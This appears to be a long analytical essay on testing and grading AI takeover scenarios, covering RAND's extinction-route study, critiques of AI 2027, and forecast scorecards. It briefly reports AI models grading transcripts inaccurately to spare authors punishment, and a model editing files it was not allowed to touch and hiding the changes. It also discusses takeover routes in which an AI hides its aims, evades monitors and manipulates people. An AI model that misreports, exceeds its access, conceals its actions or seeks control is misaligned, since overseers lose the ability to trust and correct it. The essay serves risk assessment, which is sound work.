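Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects chiefly to the step about aims, arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted the piece in 2026, he added some evidence against his own position. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. About 74% of their judgments were positive when Anthropic told them that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author punished, compared with only 3% when it told them that a positive judgment would.

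The models seem to have cared more about preventing punishment than about grading accurately. This is some evidence that AI systems can have preferences beyond their assigned task. But this preference was kind, and a takeover requires a preference that power over people would help satisfy. The result therefore weakens the reviewer's objection but doesn't fully establish this step of the argument.

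Shared steps can be too general to test. An author who replaces "the AI hides its aims from its developers" with "people don't stop the AI in time" covers more routes, but no longer tells critics where to look. It often helps to list the main ways a general step could happen and argue for each separately.

### What a refutation should cost

Suppose a reader gives AI takeover a probability of 0.20, of which the route in the story accounts for 0.01. The figures here and in the rest of this section are invented. If a critic proves that this route won't happen, 0.19 of the original probability remains for takeover by other routes and 0.80 for no takeover. These sum to 0.99, so the new probability of takeover is 0.19/0.99, which is still about 0.19, and the reader has hardly any reason to feel safer.

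Refuting a shared step lowers the probability of takeover much more. Suppose the same reader thinks there is a 50% chance that highly capable AI will acquire dangerous aims, and that 0.195 of the 0.20 comes from futures in which it does. The other 0.005 allows for takeover without that step. A critic who proved that AI will never acquire such aims would reduce the probability of takeover to 0.005/0.5, or 0.01. Even a critic who only persuaded the reader to lower the 50% to 25% would bring it down to about 0.10, a much bigger change than completely refuting the story produced.

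So critics with limited time should usually attack the steps that many scenarios share. They often attack the weapon instead, perhaps because it is easier to picture and there are experts on it. But a criticism of the weapon can lead to a more important one. Biologists told Collier, for example, that the kind of engineering in these stories would need many slow real-world experiments. The AI can choose another weapon if only diseases require such experiments. But if most ways of turning intelligence into physical power require them, the objection applies to a shared step, and people would have more time to notice what the AI was doing.

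### Why a failed story still counts

The failure of an author's stories can damage the core claim more than the calculation above suggests, because a story is also a sample of what its author can come up with. A capable author who has thought about the problem for years should be fairly likely to find a workable route to takeover if there are many, but if there are none, the author's best story should usually fail when specialists examine it.

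Suppose a good author's best story would survive scrutiny 60% of the time if the core claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. It might survive in the second case because the specialists missed a mistake. The story then fails 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. For a reader who starts at 0.20, the probability after a failure is

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 0.11

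One failed story has nearly halved the probability of the core claim, even though the route it described accounted for only 0.01. The probability fell because the failure suggests that the other routes are less likely to work too. The removal test can't prevent this, because it is applied to each detail separately and doesn't account for what the author's inability to find a better one might mean.

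Defenders can argue that these figures are too harsh. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a story that was easy to write, which may not have been their best, and they think a superintelligence would find routes that no human could. Perhaps a story like theirs would survive only 40% of the time even if the claim were true. Its failure would then lower the probability only from 0.20 to about 0.16. But its survival would also count for less, raising the probability to 0.33 instead of the 0.43 under the original figures. An author can't say that a human's story is a poor guide to what an AI could do and also expect readers to be much more worried when the story holds up.

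Repeated failures would count for more. With the original figures, each failure halves the odds, so two would lower the probability from 0.20 to about 0.06, and three to about 0.03. This assumes the failures are independent, which they rarely are. Three stories by one author might all fail because that author knows little about biology. The second and third failures would then mostly confirm what the first showed about the author. Failures by different authors, at different steps, would be stronger evidence that taking over the world is harder than it looks. If the stories all failed at the same step, readers should ask whether every route to takeover needs that step.

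An AI takeover story can be sound even if its author has made wrong predictions. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is a good reason to distrust his dates, and perhaps his confidence in general. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could take over, since the prediction concerned a different technology. The review also acknowledges that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

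### When replacement becomes evasion

An author whose story fails can reasonably write another, just as engineers replace designs that don't work. The author may also learn something from the first failure that improves the second attempt. But writing new stories becomes evasion when the failures never affect the author's confidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares are open to this charge on one point. They say that ten or a hundred stories showing many paths to ruin might be even more convincing than one. They also invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which things go well, and report that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Since they treat the weakness of optimistic stories as support for their view, they should also count it against their view if the stories about ruin kept failing.

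Collier makes a similar complaint about premises. The book gives readers a reason to expect modern AI to have alien values, which is that developers grow it through training instead of designing it by hand. But she points out that Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to write AI by hand and thought its values would change as it rapidly improved itself. Two good arguments can support the same conclusion, but if the first was important and no longer applies, the author should be somewhat less confident until the second makes up the difference.

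An author can make evasion harder by saying which details the argument depends on before critics respond. Yudkowsky and Soares partly did this by saying in the book that Sable had many options and that the timing wasn't important. They could also have said which objections would make them less confident, and by how much. Suppose an author says that the weapon is replaceable but that the AI's ability to hide its aims is not. If specialists then show that the developers would have caught the AI, the author can still write a new story, but it has to be about an AI that doesn't need to hide, and the author should explain why people would let it carry on.

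Critics can be evasive too. Someone who says the disease wouldn't work, and then objects to the money once the author replaces the disease, may never have to say what would change their mind. The reviewer at Changing Lanes did better by naming the step he doubted and then reporting an experiment that made his doubt harder to maintain.

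## Testing whether a named route could work

A story's failure counts against the core claim only if someone competent has tested the story, and few people have published such tests. The main example is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They set aside their scepticism about the danger and tried to describe in detail how an AI could wipe out humanity.

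Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One successful route would refute this, which makes the hypothesis usefully testable. But "conclusively" sets a very high bar, and a route that would probably work doesn't meet it. The findings on individual routes are therefore more informative than whether the hypothesis was refuted.

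### Three routes to extinction

The team doubts that an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even by launching every one that exists. This would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive, and even a small population could eventually repopulate the world.

Vermeer calls pathogens a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. The report's conclusion is more cautious. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

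The third route was geoengineering, meaning deliberate, large-scale change to the climate. Accelerating ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people would move to wherever they could still live. A far more extreme change could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to organise a large industrial effort and hide it from international monitors.

The team thinks that each route would be "immensely challenging" and that none could happen by accident. But Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, a concession that carries more weight because it comes from sceptics.

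There are too few existing nuclear weapons to kill everyone, and a cleverer AI launching the same weapons would not change that. But Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, says in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction "if it really wanted to". The other two routes require the AI to organise people and avoid detection, which a cleverer AI would presumably do better.

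### What the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. Most are less important for a takeover.

| Needed for extinction, according to RAND | Needed for a takeover? |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | No, only aims that control over people would serve |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | It needs some physical power, but people who obey it could provide that |
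| The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough | Not always, because people may hand over power openly |
| The ability to carry on without people | No, because people could keep working for it |

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The first requirement, an intention to cause extinction, is debatable. In Critch's story, automated companies use up the farmland and water that people need, although nobody wants anyone to die. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect extinction as a side effect of AI pursuing other goals. RAND examined deliberate attacks, so intent was bound to seem necessary.

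Experts also disagree about when an AI could meet the fourth. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, an AI that wanted to survive would have to keep people alive, but it could still rule them.

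### What the study can and can't show

RAND studied whether an AI that tried to cause human extinction could succeed, not whether an AI would try. This kept the test separate from the argument about what AIs will want, but it means that the result is a conditional probability. If, hypothetically, an AI had a 20% chance of trying and a 10% chance of succeeding when it tried, the chance of extinction by that route would be 2%. It would be a mistake to quote the 10% as the overall risk, or to dismiss the study on the grounds that AIs won't be malicious, since the study didn't examine their motives.

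The RAND team also assessed the three routes separately. People who survived one disaster would have less food and medicine to survive another, so a combination of routes might succeed even if each would fail alone. But the first disaster would also put survivors on guard and destroy infrastructure that the AI relied on. The separate results don't show which effect would be larger. They also don't cover any route that a superintelligence might find but RAND did not.

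Vermeer uses the study to recommend fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous climate-altering chemicals and better pandemic surveillance. These would help against the tested routes whether an AI or a human government was responsible. He also rejects shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The study gives this conclusion less support. The team neither ruled out extinction nor examined takeover, so someone who thinks takeover is the more likely disaster could accept every finding and still want a shutdown.

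### An AI that already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about human extinction, replied that RAND had studied the wrong stage. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, or by manipulating people and hiring them with stolen money. Once in charge, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

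This changes several of RAND's findings. An AI that governs the world doesn't have to hide a factory from inspectors, because the inspectors work for it. It can also prevent communities from isolating themselves and wait until machines can replace the people it depends on. The shortage of nuclear weapons matters less too if the AI can order more to be built.

One reader objected that this changes the question, since RAND had set out to study extinction, and losing control would not make existing nuclear weapons any deadlier. That is a fair defense of RAND, which was open about its scope, but it doesn't justify citing the study as evidence that AI can't take over.

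Rotterdam is also a weaker example than it seems. A German army had already invaded the country, so the threat to bomb more cities was easy to believe. Britain endured months of much deadlier bombing, starting later that year, and did not surrender. The Dutch regained their country after five years, with help from foreign armies. The example shows that a small amount of violence is sometimes enough to take control, but an AI would also have to keep it. The Observatory's reply identifies a gap in RAND's study but gives no tested route by which an AI would do either.

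### Kaveh on the missing physical details

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that authors explain the computer science at enormous length but cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". He has always assumed that a superintelligence is possible, and he wants them to explain whether, how and why it would kill nearly everyone.

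His main example is the last chapter of the race ending in *AI 2027*, where people are in the way of an AI that wants to cover the land with factories and solar panels. In his view, such stories treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough hacker could break into. Hauling the materials for a machine civilisation around the globe would take a long time. He also thinks that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack unnoticed, and that comparisons with chess leave out these physical bottlenecks.

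Four months earlier, the programmer George Hotz had made a similar complaint about *AI 2040*. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he mocks the scenario's data centre in the ocean and asks whether the plan accounts for barnacles. His company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he describes suppliers sending the wrong part and components failing after 20 minutes. A boat from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make, with people "barely in the loop", so a faster thinker would save little of that time.

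Kokotajlo has answered this sort of objection, though not Kaveh's essay itself. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines governments and companies converting car factories to make robots, much as they converted factories to make weapons in wartime. Superintelligent AIs in a data centre would control the robots' movements. Until there were enough robots, the AIs could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. He expects enormous pressure to do this, because whoever built a robot economy first would gain huge economic and military advantages.

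On this account, people give the AI the world's existing supply chains, so it doesn't have to duplicate them. It doesn't have to hide the factories either, since governments want them. It only has to keep its intentions and the final attack secret, and by the time of the attack in *AI 2027*, AIs run the armed forces that would be expected to notice. Kaveh's objection about detection is therefore strongest against an AI that is still working in secret, like Sable.

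Kokotajlo's answer doesn't settle how long the build-out would take. As an illustration, an AI that started with a million robots and needed a billion would have to double the number about ten times. That would take a decade at one doubling a year, and finishing within two years would require a doubling every 2.4 months. A wartime conversion shows that factories can change their products quickly, but not that they can keep doubling their output that fast.

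The three-month wait for a chip doesn't determine how many chips a manufacturer will have after two years, because the manufacturer can start a great many at once. But the wait does limit how much engineers can learn in that time. If they have to test each new chip before they can design the next, they get only eight attempts in two years, however fast they think.

Kaveh and geohot make a much better case against a date than against the core claim. Having to move materials slowly would delay an AI, but an AI that nobody could remove would have as long as it needed. geohot even thinks that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long term, though he disputes the idea of a sudden transformation. To justify the second half of the title, "and Probably Ever", Kaveh would have to show a barrier that time doesn't remove, such as people noticing the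 danger and stopping it.

### Control or extinction

The short ending of *AI 2027* is a fault if the story is meant to show that AI will kill nearly everyone in 2030. The ending would then need as much support as the rest, and Kaveh is right that it doesn't have it. But *AI 2027* holds that people have lost by the end of 2027, so if the story is meant to show only that AI will take control, most of the detail belongs in the period before that.

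Public warnings make both claims. The Anthropic researchers whose posts Axios reported in September 2026 warned mainly of extinction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano warned two months later of a potential takeover within six to twelve months. A finding that no AI could kill everyone by 2030 would greatly weaken the first warning but barely affect the second.

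Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, points out that people confuse killing huge numbers of humans, ending modern civilisation and making the species extinct. An AI might be able to do the first but not the third. Benjamin Boudreaux, a colleague of Geist's, told The Debrief that "existential risk" could even include a future in which everyone lives but no longer does anything meaningful.

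Extinction is easy to define, but a tester who examines control has to decide what would count as control. The test might be, for instance, that no government can shut the AI down at any point in ten years. If the test set no minimum duration, a week of chaos might count as a takeover, though a ten-year minimum would exclude the German occupation of the Netherlands, which lasted five years.

It is usually better to test whether AI could take control before testing whether it could cause extinction. Suppose a reader puts the chance of takeover at 20% and thinks half of all takeovers would end in extinction, which makes the chance of extinction by takeover 10%. Proof that AI can't cause extinction would remove that 10% but leave the 20% chance of takeover, while proof that AI can't take control would remove both. Even then, an AI might do terrible damage in a failed attempt.

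An author who does want to defend a claim of extinction can add much of the missing detail safely, because Kaveh's questions about haulage, factories and electricity have nothing to do with how a weapon works. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for this kind of work, such as estimating how long a superintelligence would take to develop a given technology or what resources it would need. Epoch AI takes seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion within a few years, but says almost nobody is doing this work. Such estimates would also help in assessing takeover scenarios, since people would have ten years to change their minds if an AI needed that long to build its robots.

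### Signs of a weak test

Some faults make a route look too easy and others make it look too hard:

- The defenders do nothing. Buterin's complaint about *AI 2027* is of this kind. RAND did better, because its team allowed for communities that isolate themselves and for international monitoring.
- The tester refutes only the easiest version. Archer imagines an openly hostile AI that has to build a robot army while people cut its power and bulldoze its factories. It would probably lose. He doesn't consider Kokotajlo's version, in which people build the robots because they want them.
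- A delay counts as a barrier. "This would take 20 years" refutes a story that ends in five, but an author can answer it by changing the date, unless the tester shows what people would do with the extra time.
- The AI can use only what exists today, or anything the author can imagine. The first assumption would rule out Geist's larger arsenal, and the second would let an author solve any problem by inventing a machine. A tester should say which new technologies the AI may have and how long it needs to develop them.
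- The tester decides what counts as success after seeing the result. If "not ruled out" is the verdict, alarmed readers will treat it as a pass and sceptics as a failure. The tester should have said beforehand how probable a route must be to pass, and should report an estimate even when it is a wide range.

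## Grading a scenario once its dates have passed

Readers who aren't specialists can help test a dated scenario by waiting and comparing it with events. But someone first has to turn the story into a list of predictions.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) shows how much judgment it takes to grade a scenario. It grades "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo published in August 2021 with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. The evaluator counted even loose phrases such as "The hype is building" as predictions. An AI model given the same job listed 29 predictions, and the evaluator accepted 23 of them, including two that the evaluator's own list had missed. Two graders may therefore score different sets of predictions from the same scenario.

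Each prediction then needs a resolution rule, which fixes what counts as success, by what date and according to which source. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives each of its own forecasts a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the authors never edit the wording afterwards. Even so, they graded five of their ten forecasts from 2025 as partials, two as hits and three as misses. The success rate is 70% if partials count as hits and 20% if they count as misses. The authors grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials.

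Few scenario authors write this precisely, so graders usually have to supply the rules. They should do it before looking up what happened.

Quantities and events need separate scores, because revenue can fall 10% short of a prediction but a government either nationalises a company or doesn't. Events also differ in how hard they are to predict. The evaluator of Kokotajlo's scenario multiplied a correctness score from 0 to 2 by a difficulty score from 1 to 5. A difficulty of 1 meant something already generally known, and 5 meant something no trend suggested. An obvious prediction can therefore earn at most 2 of 10 possible points, so an author gains little by including many of them.

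### Measuring the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, asked how fast AI was progressing compared with their scenario. For quantities they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In terms of time, this amounts to

pace = (time the scenario took to reach a level) / (time reality took to reach it)

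with both times starting when they published *AI 2027* in April 2025. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion that April and at $500 billion in October, six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two months. The pace was therefore 2/6, or 0.33. If the scenario meant the end of June, the answer is closer to 3/6, or 0.5. So early in a scenario, a few weeks' ambiguity can change a grade a lot.

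The same ratio gives new dates for later events. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, this period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

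### The grades for 2025

They concluded that quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The main results were:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
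| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Rivals 3–9 months behind the leading company | The top US companies were 0–2 months apart |
| Rapid growth in computing power | Mostly on pace, though probably no training run was much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| AI increasingly speeds up software research | Behind pace |

Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. In a survey, they predicted a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. *AI 2027*'s miss is therefore weak evidence of unusually bad forecasting.

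The low grade for software research is partly due to an inaccurate starting estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Suppose an author believes that AI makes research 20% faster and predicts 30% by the end of the year, but the true figures are 10% and 20%. The improvement was as large as predicted, but a grader who compares the final figure with the author's initial 20% would find no improvement.

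Lifland and Kokotajlo also report two grades for the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that was published. Readers could only have relied on the published graph, so the lower figure is probably the fairer grade for the published forecast, though the higher one is more useful for judging the model.

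The overall score also depends on how graders average the results. The AI Futures Project graded 15 quantities, seven of which concerned computing power. The mean of all 15 scores is 75% and the median is 84%. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives between 58% and 66%. As a simplified example of why the results differ, if seven predictions about computing power each score 1.0 and eight predictions spread across four other categories each score 0.5, the mean of the individual scores is 0.73 but the mean of the category averages is 0.60.

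The authors preferred the category average because they consider computing power less central to the pace of AI than what companies achieve with it. That is a good reason, and they don't seem to have chosen the average to flatter themselves, since it lowered their own score.

The authors can be more generous when they grade events. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors saw little of this but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was correct because people were using agents more autonomously. They judged the danger from biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels, although both did so partly as a precaution. They were stricter about a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, admitting that it was already true when they published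 it.

Most of the authors did not expect a score of 100%, so a pace of 65% is a better result than it sounds. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile scenario for speed. If the intelligence explosion comes in mid-2027 in the story and Kokotajlo's median of 2028 meant the middle of that year, Kokotajlo expected a pace of about 27/39, or 69%, which is close to the February result.

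### The forecasts move back

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their post saying that, on a preliminary analysis of newer data, the pace was more like 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which quantities are included and how they are averaged. It described the early 2026 chapter, about automated coding, as very accurate, and the next one, in which China brings its AI companies together in a national effort, as "more of a miss".

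The authors had also dropped from the list the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. This is reasonable for estimating the current speed of AI, but a reader judging the authors' reliability should include the old predictions. Kokotajlo then wondered in the comments whether they should also have excluded public interest in AI, their biggest error, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. One reader trusted the authors' chosen survey more than their impression that interest had grown. Kokotajlo agreed that people with no other evidence should do the same.

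The AI 2027 team's forecasts first moved later and then earlier. The table combines dates from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) and the project's own updates.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) or superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
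| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. This second milestone is harder to reach, so the last change is even larger than it looks.

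The April revision had two causes. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His change to this threshold is harder for an outsider to check than the new doubling time, which came from measurements.

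### Five months ahead

The November revision relied mostly on METR, which had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many tests into a single score and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

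From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. The arithmetic is roughly 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72. *AI 2027* reaches that speed-up about five months later, so by this measure real progress was ahead of the scenario.

This made the scenario look more accurate but cast doubt on the authors' models. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Anyone who took that model literally should have suspected that METR's figure was too high. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the speed-up was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The report would then raise the probability that the speed-up was real from 4% to only 20%. Lifland and colleagues concluded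 instead that the model was wrong. They may be right, but they reached no firm view about which part of it had failed.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The evidence has several weaknesses. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on its assumptions about how difficult the tests were. At 1.1, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up due to AI of only 1.08. At METR's central estimate, the speed-up due to AI is 1.45 if AI's share of the acceleration is 50% instead of 80%. The measurements also cover only one company. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this.

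The most detailed objection so far came on 22 November from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the findings concern the automation of AI research and not the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that is superhuman at everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think AI will lack data from other fields, and METR did not study whether it will. Tadepalli also thinks some of the acceleration probably comes from more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training.

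The new forecasts will be hard to grade if they fail. They assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the authors don't say exactly what would count as one. If the companies paused for two months in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared that year, the authors and their critics could disagree about whether the forecast had been tested. Until August 2026, even the project's own members hadn't agreed on this, with some allowing for government intervention and others assuming there would be none.

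A milestone due at the end of December is similarly ambiguous. On a typical curve from the original model, AI should by then complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. On a curve from the authors' newer model, the figure is about a year. An AI that managed tasks that take a person two months would be well ahead of the first curve and far behind the second, so a grader needs to choose between them before the result is known.

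### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario has had more time to be tested. The 2025 evaluation judged 19 of its 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct. The share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a scenario builds on the last. The evaluator was an outsider but not fully independent, and changed several verdicts after consulting Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The evaluator also spent only about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition.

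Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that AI would earn enough by 2023 to cover its training costs, that models would reason in notes to themselves before answering, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He was wrong that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political worlds and that new factories would end the chip shortage in 2024.

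In his 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that useful AI agents would arrive in 2025. He was wrong about how companies would build them. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. A critic in 2021 could have correctly rejected the Diplomacy step and still been badly wrong to conclude that agents would not arrive by 2025.

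Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda overall, but that it might be exactly as widespread as he had predicted without anyone realising. A grader who accepted that defence could not count any observation against the prediction.

People may also study this scenario because it did well, while forgetting others that failed. If 20 people had written equally detailed stories in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of matching this record by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would match it. But very few people wrote anything like it, so luck is a less convincing explanation for its record than for a successful stock-picker's.

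When Collier asked how much this record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier scenario but includes more technological leaps, including the intelligence explosion. Jan Kulveit has bet that it will prove less accurate than the earlier scenario, and the result should be informative if someone grades both by the same rules.

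### How graders give too much credit

Authors who grade themselves know what they meant, which helps with ambiguous passages but also tempts them to credit what they meant over what they wrote. Outside graders have no such stake, but they can be just as generous. In April 2026 the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) classified 53 predictions from the scenario: 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The creator reports that 51% are confirmed, ahead or on track. A critic could report that only 26% are confirmed, and a supporter could leave out the last two groups and report 87%. The creator also writes that most capability predictions are running behind, but only four predictions have that label, so some of the late ones are presumably among the 13 labelled "emerging". It helps to check for categories like this, in which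 a prediction can never count as a failure.

Graders can also choose which sentence of the scenario to compare with an event. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities by itself. The tracker matches this with Agent-2, from early 2027 in the story, and lists it as about a year early. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares the same report with a sentence about Agent-1 from late 2025, which would make it a few months late. Both comparisons are defensible, so the event doesn't clearly show whether the scenario is ahead of or behind real events.

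FutureSearch is even more generous elsewhere. In *AI 2027*, the leading company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch sees a parallel in the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its demands. The theme is similar, but the two events involve different people doing different things. A grader can catch such loose matches by asking whether anyone reading the original sentence in 2025 would have expected the event. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details of a story were right. It had forecast superhuman coders later than *AI 2027* did, and despite the parallels it moved its date only from 2032 to 2031.

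A good scorecard includes apparent successes that the grader decided not to count. *Situational Awareness* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays of the same name, gives him no credit for AI revenue growth despite favourable headlines. He had sketched about $100 billion a year, and the most generous estimate was about $60 billion. The grader also lists what would change the grades.

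### From early chapters to takeover

The predictions that have graded well so far are mostly about how fast AI is improving and how much money it makes. They can still affect a reader's estimate of the chance of a takeover. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will advance as quickly as in *AI 2027*, and puts the chance of takeover at 30% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of takeover is then 15%. If the early predictions prove accurate enough to raise the 40% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 25%. But the 30% doesn't change, because benchmark scores and revenue don't show what a superintelligence would want or whether people could stop it.

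Benchmark results also do little to settle the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that they differ crucially on how good a guide benchmarks are to human-level AI.

Some events seem closer to the takeover itself. When researchers told Mythos to break out of a restricted environment, it did, and then emailed one of them. That is evidence of what it can do, but it had been following instructions. In another test, it edited files it wasn't supposed to and hid the changes without being told to, which is more relevant to misalignment. Anthropic called this reckless, but it is still far from seeking power.

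A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that graders can measure benchmarks but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. This is only partly true of *AI 2027*. If companies build systems as capable as Agent-4, outside investigators could look for the kind of sabotage that researchers discover in the story, and finding none after a thorough search would count against the scenario. For the test to be fair, the investigators would need to agree beforehand on which systems are capable enough, what counts as sabotage and how much access they need.
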